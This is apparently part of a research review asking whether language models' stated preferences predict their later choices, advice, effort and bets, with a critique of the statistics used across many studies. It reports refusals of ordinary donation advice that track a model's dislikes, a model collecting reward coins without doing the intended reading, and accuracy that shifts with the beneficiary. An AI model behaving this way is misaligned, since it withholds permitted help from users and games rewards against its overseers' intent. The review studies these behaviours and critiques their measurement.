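Rewards had a similar flaw, because a model could collect coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 finished its reward sessions with an average of 1,150 coins. Each visit earned at most 20 coins, so it averaged at least 57 visits per session, but it read only about 12 letters. It was clearly pursuing coins, so its visits are little evidence of how it felt about criticism. Opus 4 did this much less. In one session, it stopped visiting rooms after writing that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins.

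The criticism room may not have been unpleasant to the models. Its letters often attacked the model as hollow or inauthentic, a topic close to the question of whether it is conscious. When the favourites room seemed out of reach, Sonnet 4 sometimes chose the criticism room, reasoning that it offered similar philosophical discussion. Some visits that seem to contradict the stated preference could therefore be consistent with it.

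A better version of the experiment would charge for each letter and give the coins a use. It would also report separately the number of letters read before and after the coins were introduced. Sonnet 4 read about ten letters in a typical reward session, but the first four came before the coins, so the averages understate how much its behaviour changed.

Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a 42-item questionnaire on wellbeing, with total scores from 42 to 294. Opus 4's score averaged 178 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of about 5. When the prompt asked it to put its answers in a code block, the average rose to 204. Scores were repeatable in either format, but an irrelevant change of format moved the average by about five standard deviations. If they had compared one of these scores with behaviour, the result could have depended on which format they used.

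### Advice and refusals

Advice to a user follows stated preferences much more closely. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The options were 72 entities that a person might donate to (the published prompts leave out what kind). For each pair, they asked the models which entity had the most positive impact on the world. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

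In separate conversations, a user who had just won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

We can convert these correlations into rough rates of agreement by assuming that the scores behind each ranking follow a normal distribution. A rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings put a pair in the same order about 89% of the time, and 0.98 means about 94%. By the same calculation, the two ways of stating a preference agree on about 87% of pairs. These figures are estimates for the rankings, since Slama and colleagues don't publish how often the individual answers matched. Calculating kappa would also require a category that means the same thing on every pair, and these pairs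 don't have an obvious one.

Advice therefore matched the pairwise preferences at least as well as a second way of stating those preferences did, probably because the two pairwise questions were nearly the same. A model that judges one entity to do more good than another will naturally recommend it to someone who wants to donate. The phrase "most positive impact on the world" also elicits a judgment about the world as much as a preference. The result shows that these judgments are stable across conversations, because a model giving advice couldn't see its earlier answers. But it isn't a test of commitment, because no money changed hands and the model had nothing to lose.

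Refusals are more informative because the model withholds help. In most of the study, Slama and colleagues made sure the model answered by supplying the opening words of its answer or telling it how to begin. Without this, the models often declined to give donation advice. The researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts needed to get an answer. All five models took more attempts for entities they had rated lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

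Rank correlations don't show how much the size of this effect varied between models. According to Slama and colleagues' regression, if both entities in a pair scored one standard deviation below average, Model D needed about 43 more attempts than for an average pair, while Model A needed about one more. Yet their rank correlations were fairly close, at 0.66 for Model D and 0.57 for Model A.

It's also unclear whether the preference caused the refusals. If some of the entities are politically controversial, a model might rate them as doing less good, and it might separately have been trained to avoid recommending anything controversial. The ratings and refusals would then be correlated even if neither affected the other. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations.

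The reasons models gave for refusing also varied with how much they preferred the entity. Three of the models said that donating was a personal decision in 51–61% of their refusals for the least preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96–99% for the most preferred quarter. On a separate reading test, when a less preferred entity stood to benefit, Model C was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. The rules about cheating were presumably the same whoever received the money, so this objection was probably not its whole reason for refusing.

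### The quality of the work

Slama and colleagues used that reading test as part of a study of whether models work harder for causes they prefer. The questions came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a particular entity in a competition. If preferences affect performance, a model should answer more accurately when it likes the entity.

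| Model | Correlation between preference and accuracy | Correlation between dislike and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 (not significant) | Never refused |
| B | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | −0.24 (not significant) | −0.54 |
| E | −0.10 (not significant) | 0.23 (not significant) |

Two of the five models did better for entities they preferred. Before running the study, Slama and colleagues decided to call a result in two models "weak" evidence of a general pattern. Model D showed the opposite pattern, refusing more often and answering less accurately when an entity it preferred would benefit. The difference in accuracy narrowly missed their threshold for significance in the main set of 9,427 questions, but passed it in a smaller set of 3,270.

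Despite the correlation of 0.64, Model C's accuracy ranged only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. A user would not notice a difference that small, but with thousands of questions per entity it can still produce a consistent ranking.

On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, no model did significantly better for the entities it preferred. These were 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. To reduce computation, Slama and colleagues used only each model's five most and five least preferred entities. When they reanalysed the BoolQ results for those ten entities alone, Model B's effect was no longer significant, leaving only Model C's. The tests on longer tasks could easily have missed effects of the size found on BoolQ.

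Zhou and Ackerman ran a more direct test on the seven models whose held-out stated choices they had predicted with 94.4% accuracy. To see whether these preferences would motivate the models, they had them write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that the text was for a competition and that, if it won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome.

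Each outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Some outcomes were political policies, and the others involved saving animals or people of a given nationality or religion. Three language models then judged the two texts in both orders, without knowing which outcome went with which text.

The judges chose the texts that models wrote for preferred outcomes in 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). If preferred outcomes made models write better, this rate should have been well over half. The difference was not significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Larger gaps in utility didn't raise the rate, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

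Zhou and Ackerman checked that the models could write better and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the judges chose the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to perform well or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

These controls make the null result much more convincing. A plea for effort improved the models' work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they had room to write better. The harmful outcomes also show that the models took some account of the prompt's description of what the sponsor would fund.

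In three of the four groups, even the dispreferred outcomes saved people or animals, so a model might try equally hard for either kind of outcome. But models also did no better for preferred outcomes than with a competition prompt that had no outcome attached, even when the prize was 1,000 human lives. If they were working for these outcomes at all, they should have done better than with that prompt.

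Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". That is probably right for the prompts they used, or at least any effect was small. An outcome that could really be delivered might still have an effect, since the sponsor in the prompts did not exist and a model had little evidence that it did. A model may have written worse for harmful causes because training taught it to avoid helping them, whether or not it treated the sponsor as real.

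Some evidence also points the other way. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it. But persistence is not the same as quality, and a model could plausibly stop working sooner on a task for one cause without writing less well for it.

### Bets and games

Two further studies used a different decision for the behavioural measure than for the stated one. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks. All eight gave the human a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

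For six of the tasks, the researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by the expert and ten by the algorithm, along with the outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model had to bet $100 on which would do better next. Each was the more accurate predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would bet on each equally often.

The models favoured the algorithm instead. They bet on it 69.9% of the time when predicting students' performance and 69.6% when predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. On heart disease, where the preference was weakest, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the doctor 34.6%, and made no clear choice the rest of the time.

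If we take the human as every model's stated favourite, the models' bets on heart disease matched that preference 34.6% of the time. The sensible benchmark is 50% rather than 100%, because matching it every time would have meant betting on the doctor even when the doctor was no better than a coin toss.

The models also didn't win or lose any money on the bet. More importantly, they had seen each predictor's record when they bet but not when they gave their ratings. A person might say that she generally trusts doctors more than software and still bet on the software after seeing it get nine out of ten cases right. The difference in information can't explain why the models also favoured algorithms with the weaker record, but it makes the ratings and bets poor measures of a single preference. A cleaner comparison would show the models the same records before both questions.

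Bo and colleagues collected these results in mid-2024 and repeated the experiment with six newer models in January 2026, so the figures here describe only the older models.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared 15 standard choice tasks from behavioural economics with three games. Each task is meant to isolate a particular preference, such as concern for other people or for the environment. In the games, such concerns can conflict with the player's own payoff. In the first, a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. In the second, players must contribute enough to avert a shared disaster, and in the third, they draw on a resource that can run out.

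One study gave the models 24 personas with different priorities and estimated their preferences separately from choice tasks and from games. Preferences estimated from the choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games. But a model of behaviour fitted to one game predicted choices in the other games with some success.

Players with identical preferences can behave differently in a game because they plan differently. Suppose a player can take 8 fish now and leave none, or take 4 now and 6 in the next round. If the player gives later catches a weight of δ compared with immediate ones, waiting is worth

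4 + 6δ

and taking everything is worth 8. With δ = 1, waiting wins by 10 to 8. With δ = 0.5, it loses by 7 to 8. The player switches at δ = 2/3. Someone who saw only the second player might conclude that it cared less about preserving the stock, when it simply gave less weight to the future.

Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and decision-making habits together. Besides this discounting, they allow for players who look only one step ahead, repeat their last move, or sometimes choose at random. A player's choices also depend on its beliefs. If it expects its partner to take all the fish next round, it has no reason to leave any, even if it wants the stock to survive.

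The success in predicting other games suggests that the language models have something stable that the standard tasks missed. Some of it could be a way of playing shared across the games, though, since all three pose a similar dilemma and the fitted models include habits as well as preferences.

None of the five studies calculates how often a stated choice and a later choice between the same two options agree:

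| Study | Second measure | What the model stood to gain or lose | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagliabue and Dung | Rooms entered and letters read | Had to answer the letters it opened; coins bought only entry | Share of letters |
| Slama and colleagues | Advice, refusals and accuracy | Nothing; donations were only described | Rank correlation |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Quality of writing | Nothing; the sponsor was fictional | Share of comparisons won |
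| Bo and colleagues | Bets on a human or an algorithm | Nothing; the money was fictional | Average ratings and share of bets |
| Abels and colleagues | Moves in three games | Payoffs within the game | Accuracy of predicted choices |

### Why choice, advice and effort can come apart

A model could choose one outcome over another every time and still not work harder for it, even if both measurements are correct. A slight preference can be enough to decide a choice but too small to motivate extra effort. For example, someone offered $10 or $10.01 will take the larger amount every time, but she won't write a better essay for an extra cent.

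Utility models make this easy to overlook because they measure preferences by how consistent the choices are. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 between two log-scores means that the higher-scoring option is chosen about 95% of the time. For the person choosing between $10 and $10.01, the gap would be enormous, since she never picks the smaller sum. The scores show which option she prefers and how reliably she picks it, but not what she would give up to get it. So it isn't too surprising that larger utility gaps didn't produce better writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. To measure how much a model values an outcome, a researcher has to test whether the model will accept something unwanted to get it, such as a longer or more tedious task.

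Models also have a reason to do good work that doesn't depend on the prize. Developers train them to help the user, and the user wanted to win in every version of the competition, whatever the sponsor's cause. But a plea to perform well gives the model information about what the user wants, and it led to failure reports that were more detailed and about 66 words longer. A model that cares only about satisfying the user would respond to the plea and ignore the prize, which is roughly what happened. Slama and colleagues likewise suggest that training for helpfulness may mask preferences between entities.

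This might also explain why the clearest effects involve giving less help. Models refused more often to advise on entities they rated low, and wrote worse for harmful causes. Developers train models to decline some requests, so models have learned when to hold back. They have probably had much less training in doing unusually good work for causes they rate highly. Extra effort also can't improve a model's score much on a reading test, because accuracy depends mostly on whether it understands the passage.

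Advice differs from choice for another reason, which is that it's meant to serve someone else. A model might prefer writing crossword clues to sorting words and still tell a user to sort the words first because they are due tomorrow. The film recommendations in Jee and Shaw's study are another example. Slama and colleagues found close agreement because their preference question was about what does the most good, which is also what a donor usually wants to know.

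The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study could not choose which outcome they would write for, so a null result for effort is compatible with perfect agreement between stated choices and commitments. An experiment could test both choice and effort by using writing tasks in the matched design and adding a third condition, in which the researcher assigns the tasks at random. That condition would show whether a model writes better when it is assigned the task it prefers.

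## What comparisons with hypothetical scenarios show

Many studies compare a model's answer to a general question about its values with its choice in a hypothetical scenario where those values conflict. Both are things the model says, so these studies don't compare its words with its actions, even though they seem to.

Labels such as "revealed preference" and "enacted value" encourage readers to treat answers about hypothetical scenarios as actions, and other papers repeat these labels when they cite the work. Zhou and Ackerman list *Alignment Revisited* among studies showing that measured values "need not become behavioral commitments". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites it as finding a substantial divergence between stated and revealed preferences. Neither description is wrong if choosing a lettered option in a hypothetical scenario counts as behaviour, but a reader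 who saw only the citation would probably assume that a model had taken an action rather than answered a question about one.

### General principles and particular cases

For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han wrote 23 general questions and 124 scenarios about morality, risk, fairness and other subjects. They asked a model each general question in 11 wordings and treated the model's most frequent answer as its stated principle.

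In Gu, Wang and Han's trolley example, which involves an autonomous car, GPT-4.1 agreed that one life may be sacrificed to save five. It then chose to swerve away from five pedestrians when this would strike one other person, but not when it would strike two. They count the refusal to swerve as a deviation from the utilitarian principle of minimising total harm, which the model had endorsed.

But GPT had endorsed sacrificing only one person. Someone can accept one death to save five, hesitate at two and refuse at four without contradiction. GPT's explanation is odder than its choice, because it said that swerving would harm two people who were not otherwise at risk, which is equally true of the one person it had been willing to hit.

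The simplest measure of deviation is the change in the share of answers that favour the stated principle. If a model favours it in 9 of 11 general wordings but only 5 of 10 scenarios, the deviation is |5/10 − 9/11| = 0.32. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of this deviation is probably noise, because changes in either direction count as positive and each question had only about five scenarios. A model that favoured a principle half the time in both formats would show a deviation of about 0.2 by chance.

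They also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

Σ P(principle in scenarios) × log₁₀ [P(principle in scenarios) / P(principle when stated)]

The sum runs over the two competing principles, and the example above gives 0.11. If a model never states a principle but follows it in a scenario, the divergence would be infinite, so Gu, Wang and Han add 0.001 to each stated probability. GPT's highest score, 3.000, is log₁₀(1/0.001), and would have been 4 if they had added 0.0001 instead.

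They conclude from this measure that context affects GPT (0.70 on average) much more than Gemini (0.42). But two of the 23 questions account for a third of GPT's total, and without them its average would be 0.50.

The effect of context is harder to defend in a dating scenario. Answering as "Peter", GPT chose a very attractive woman earning $70,000 over a woman of average appearance earning $90,000. Answering as "Kate", who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the average-looking man with the higher income. Only the names and genders had changed. GPT explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and did not mention gender.

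Gu, Wang and Han also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average. It chose more often in the scenarios. The published deviations therefore cover only the two models that usually stated a principle.

### Sixteen values and 3,000 dilemmas

*Mind the Gap*, by Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, examines how much such neutral answers matter. It builds on an experiment from *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), in which Chiu, Wang and colleagues drew up 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked models which value in every pair was more important and ranked the values by the answers.

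They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, the model discovers that another AI has been manipulating its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. If the model chooses to report it, that counts as a win for truthfulness and any other values that support reporting, and as a loss for the values that oppose it.

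The correlation between the stated ranking of values and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy came 14th in the stated ranking and first in the dilemmas. With only 16 values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, so the results don't show that the models' choices reverse their stated priorities.

These models had to choose one side every time. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 models, both with and without the neutral answers "Equal" and "Depends". They left neutral answers out of the rankings.

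| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Never | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the abstract questions only | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the abstract questions and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

A correlation of 0.2 means that the two rankings put about 57% of pairs of values in the same order, and a correlation of 0.7 means that they do so for about 75%. The conversion is the same as the one used for the donation advice correlations.

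The models often gave the neutral answers. Even the most decisive one gave them in 48% of the abstract comparisons, and some gave almost nothing else. In the dilemmas, the Llama models still mostly chose a side, while versions of Mistral's 8B model almost never did.

Mahajan and colleagues argue that a neutral option in the abstract questions filters out weak preferences, and that the remaining strong ones do carry over into the dilemmas. This is plausible, but the wording may also have helped. The questions were changed from, for example, which value is "more important to uphold" to which should take priority when the two conflict, which is much closer to the choice in a dilemma. If the forced-choice condition kept the original wording, as their description suggests, some of the improvement could come from the new wording.

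In the middle condition, more capable models also had more similar rankings. The rank correlation with capability was 0.58 among 16 models (p = 0.02), but the ordinary correlation was 0.42 and not significant. No such relationship appeared in the other two conditions.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap between the models' stated rankings and their choices. They used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to give each model its own stated ranking and instruct it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B moved somewhat closer to their stated rankings, but many models moved further away, and the Claude models did so consistently. Mahajan and colleagues note that an earlier study by Liu and others improved alignment by about 23% with three values, but by only about 4% with six.

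Even a perfectly obedient model might fail this test, because each action usually reflects several values. Suppose a model ranks truthfulness first and professionalism last, but the truthful action is nearly always the professional one. If the model follows instructions and tells the truth every time, it will nearly always choose the professional action, and professionalism will finish near the top of the dilemma ranking. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than it seems, with or without the system prompt.

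### What dropping neutral answers does

Offering a neutral option can change measured agreement even if the model stays the same. In an invented example, a model faces 100 pairs of options, each once in the abstract and once in a scenario. It has a firm preference on 40 pairs and chooses the same option both times. On the other 60 it has no preference and picks at random if it has to choose one. Its choices will match on all 40 firm preferences and about 30 of the other pairs, so raw agreement is about 70%.

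Now suppose the model can answer the abstract questions neutrally, and does so on 50 of the 60 items where it has no preference. The researcher drops those 50, leaving the 40 firm items and 10 others. About 5 of those 10 will match by chance, so agreement rises to about 45 out of 50.

Finally, suppose the scenarios also allow neutral answers. The model answers "it depends" in 94 of them, including all 50 where it was neutral before, and it matches on four of the remaining six.

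| Neutral answers allowed | Items kept | Matches | Agreement on kept items | Matches as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| Abstract questions only | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 67% | 4% |

The 90% figure correctly measures how often a preference holds in a scenario when the model was willing to state it, but it doesn't cover the other half of the items, where the model was not. The 67% figure is almost meaningless, since one different answer would change it to 50% or 83%.

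We can also count "neutral" as a third answer and keep every item. In the last row, the model was neutral both times on 50 items and chose the same option both times on four, so raw agreement is 54%. But a model that is neutral on half the abstract questions and 94% of the scenarios would match about 48.5% of the time by chance if its other answers were split evenly between the two options, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.11.

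*Mind the Gap* compares rankings rather than individual items, but dropping neutral answers has a similar effect. If a model chose a side in 5% of the dilemmas, only 150 choices would be left to rank 16 values. The paper's near-zero correlations may therefore reflect the lack of data more than a difference in the models' values between the two formats. A matched comparison of stated choices and commitments would have the same problem, so its rule for handling refusals needs to be set in advance.

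### Actions, advice and diagnoses

The choice of statistic can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models to imagine themselves in one of 12 countries and in a context such as work or religion, and to rate how far they agreed with 56 values, such as loyalty and social power. The models then chose between two short descriptions of actions, one expressing agreement with the value and one expressing disagreement. This gave 7,392 items per model.

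The best model, GPT-4o mini, had an "alignment rate" of only 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 0.18. But these rates are F1 scores, which leave out every item where the model agreed with the value and also chose the agreeing action. Those are most of the items. Shen and colleagues also print the number of mismatches, and by that count the models were consistent more than 80% of the time:

| Model | "Alignment rate" (F1) | Raw agreement | Estimated kappa |
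|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 84.5% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 85.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 80.8% | 0.14 |

The kappas are rough reconstructions because the full table of joint answers is not published. If x is the number of items on which both answers were "disagree", F1 is 2x / (2x + mismatches). GPT-4o mini had 1,144 mismatches, so x is about 740 given its published F1 score, and the remaining cells follow from the published counts. The result is approximate because the published F1 scores are averages over groups of scenarios.

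GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why kappa is useful here. It matched almost as often as the other models, but it hardly ever chose an action that expressed disagreement. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected a value and then picked the action meant to express that value.

Some mismatches may come from flawed test items. One model rejected "social power" at work, defined as control over others and dominance, but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines, which could simply describe a manager's job. People from the relevant countries checked 90 of the actions and judged that 88% correctly reflected the intended attitude. An error rate of around 12% could account for much of a 15% mismatch rate.

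In *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, then chose what advice to give in 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts. In one post, a mother complains that her ex is taking their three-year-old to his new partner's house without consulting her. The options, which each stand for a different value, include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting, and reminding him of the family's traditions.

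The questionnaire scores and the choices had an average correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests, so the mismatch between them is not unique to language models. Four of the models found the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time, which suggests that the mismatch was not simply a failure to recognise the values.

The models' choices were almost identical, however, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. They also correlated at 0.99 with the human participants' average choices. This suggests that the quality of the advice probably determined many of the answers. Proposing a meeting is sensible whatever one's values, so a model can recommend it without caring much about the value that option represents. Individual people differed from one another far more, so the options alone did not determine everyone's choices.

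Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred how models weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms. Suppose a doctor thinks missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm. She should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If she waits until the probability reaches 25%, her decisions imply a ratio of only three.

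For each case, the models gave a probability of disease and, separately, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained these decisions, and also asked the models what costs they would use. All the models overstated how much worse they treated a missed disease than a false alarm. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs predicted correctly:

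| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because they come from the same decisions they are used to predict. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, a pattern that is easy to fit. Still, the reported costs performed strikingly poorly, and Abels and colleagues cite the study as evidence that stated preferences do not always reliably predict later behaviour. However, the decisions used to judge the reported costs also varied with the prompt. When it included the probability that the model itself had given, the models deferred less and the inferred costs changed substantially.

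Yamin and colleagues call these decisions "consequential choices". They would be consequential in a hospital, but no patient's treatment depended on the models' answers.

### Can a realistic scenario stand in for a real choice?

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that the model in the trolley example had no good reason to think the choice was real. The same objection applies to all of these experiments, so the two answers could differ even if the model always did what it said it would do in a scenario.

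The missing consequence may not affect the result, however, because a language model learns about its situation mostly through text, in real use as well as in experiments. An agent that handles a company's email might read something very similar to a well-written dilemma. If the model can't tell the difference, it should choose as it would if the situation were real.

Chiu and colleagues provide some support for this. They report that the values models favour in the dilemmas predict their behaviour on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where a model that complies actually produces the harmful text. Differences in safety training could explain both the choices and the behaviour, but the dilemma choices do seem to contain information about how models behave outside the dilemmas.

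The reply is more plausible for some scenarios than others. A model is unlikely to mistake "You are Peter" or a two-sentence story about a car for its actual situation, particularly when the prompt ends by asking for A or B. A simulated inbox with working tools would be much more convincing. A researcher could test the reply by telling the model in half the trials that the situation is imaginary. If its choices changed, it must have treated the two halves differently, but identical choices could also mean that it took the situation to be imaginary in both halves.

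Even a model that believes a scenario may have nothing at stake, because most of these scenarios involve harm to other people. A model that believed five pedestrians were in danger would give up nothing by swerving. Its choice might be good evidence of how it would decide for others, but not of whether it would accept a tedious task or go without one it preferred.

These studies can measure how far abstract answers carry over to particular cases, which is useful to know even when the choices have no consequences. A school that asks a model whether it values privacy presumably wants to know what it will do with a pupil's essay. In one of the dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues, a creative-writing teacher's AI finds a coded cry for help about a student's home life, although it has been told to grade technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet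 did not. The models' general rankings of privacy and care would predict that decision poorly if the school had forced them to rank every pair of values, and probably better if it had let them say "it depends".

Being more precise is difficult because most of these experiments change several things at once. They replace a general question with a specific one, a value with an action, and often a question about the model with a question about someone else. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) uses a cleaner design. It keeps pairwise choices between countries or outcomes and varies the context in which the model is deployed, so a change in the answers can't come from a doubtful match between a value and an action.

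## How to interpret a gap or a match

A matched experiment produces four counts, and the same counts can have different causes. In the invented example of 200 pairs of tasks, a model's stated choices and its commitments disagreed on 28 pairs. The model may have wanted something different when it had to do the work, or it may answer both kinds of question unreliably. The 172 matches also need explaining, because chance alone would have produced about 161.

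### Five questions about a gap

The questions below are best asked in order, because a bad answer to one can make the later ones pointless. For example, the direction of the mismatches means little if both methods produce self-contradictory results.

| Question | Worrying answer | What it suggests | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is each method repeatable? | A method often contradicts itself | Noise may explain the gap | Repeat each arm, with a second wording |
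| Are the items too lopsided? | The model nearly always picks the same kind of task | Kappa depends on a few exceptions | Add pairs that the model finds closer |
| Do refusals differ between arms? | The model declines more in one arm | The arms no longer cover the same items | Allow "neither" in both arms |
| Do the mismatches run one way? | Most go in the same direction | The consequence shifts choices, or one arm is noisier | Run each item about 20 times per arm |
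| Does the gap change with the size of the consequence? | It stays the same | The wording may matter more than the work | Vary the length of the task in both arms |

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that repeatability comes first because noise in a measure limits how closely it can agree with anything else. Asking the same question again tests only one kind of reliability. Another is whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Lin describes a study by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier research had found in GPT models.

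A good control uses two wordings of the stated question and two of the commitment. If the two stated wordings disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the commitments, there is no reason to think the consequence caused the gap. If the two wordings within each method agree closely, noise can't explain a large gap between the methods.

Lopsided items can lower kappa on their own, as they did in the marketing study. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models that sorted other models' answers into two categories agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was only 0.60. It was highest for questions in Hindi, where the rarer category came up most often. A preference study can look for the same pattern by adding pairs whose options are closer in appeal. If kappa is much higher on those pairs, the choice of items probably affected the original figure more than the two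 methods did.

Refusals can also depend on the method. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) got usable answers 71.9% of the time when asking models to value one outcome in terms of another, but 92.3% of the time when describing the outcome's intensity in words. Allowing "neither" in both arms of a matched experiment helps explain the refusals. A model that declines the same pairs in both arms probably objects to the tasks, whereas one that declines only when it has to do the work is responding to the consequence.

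A researcher can use McNemar's test to check whether the mismatches run mostly in one direction. It calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if both directions were equally likely. The example had 16 pairs where the model named the milder task and committed to the harsher one, and 12 where it did the reverse. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 57% of the time. A split of 24 to 4 would leave raw agreement at 86%, but one at least that uneven would occur by chance only about twice in 10,000 experiments. With few mismatches, even a ratio of almost two to one can easily occur by chance. *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel mathematical proofs are, reports a split of 15 to 8 with a p-value of 0.21.

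Unequal noise can produce a one-way gap, so such a gap doesn't prove that the consequence changed the model's preference. Suppose a model prefers the milder task on all 200 items. It picks that task 95% of the time when asked, but only 75% of the time when it has to do the work, perhaps because it reasons for longer and its answers vary more. In a single run of each arm, the model would state a preference for the milder task but commit to the harsher one on about 48 items, and do the reverse on only about 8.

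O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) make this argument about people in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, showing that stable preferences needn't produce equal percentages under two methods. Their basic condition for stability is that each person should favour the same option more than half the time under both. Researchers can apply this to a language model by running each item about 20 times in each arm and comparing the majority answers. In the example, the majority answers would nearly always match, even though the mismatches split six to one.

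Finally, the researcher can vary the size of the consequence in both arms, for example by lengthening the list of words to sort. If longer lists deter the model only when it has to sort them, the expected work probably explains the gap. If the model instead chooses sorting ten points less often in the commitment arm at every length, the extra wording in the commitment prompt could be responsible. The researcher can also add a third prompt, which tells the model that its choice will take effect but another agent will do the task. If the gap persists under this prompt, the model's own work isn't the cause.

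### How much depends on the instrument

Passing all five checks would show that two particular prompts tend to get different answers. Other prompts might give different results. Hung tested how much a measured preference changes when the instrument changes but the models and outcomes stay the same.

The study covered 15 outcomes relevant to model welfare, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each, for a total of 11,400 calls:

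| Instrument | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states, as in *Utility Engineering* |
| Numerical scale | Collects points until a numbered cost becomes too high, as in the shutdown and deletion game |
| Verbal scale | Does the same with the cost described in words, as in the pain and pleasure game |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another |
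| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two options it is about to choose |

Hung analysed the answers with generalisability theory, which divides the variation in measurements among its possible sources. Suppose GPT's answers show a stronger aversion to shutdown than Gemini's. This counts as a stable difference between the models if it appears under all five instruments, but as one that depends on the instrument if it appears under forced choice and reverses on the numerical scale.

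The method needs complete data, and three models were missing too much of it. The main analysis therefore covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between outcomes that all models and instruments share | 17.9% |
| Differences between models that hold across instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between instruments that hold across models | 29.7% |
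| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

The headline figure compares the two rows about differences between models. With the unrounded components, 87.6% of the variation specific to a model depends on the instrument (0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279)).

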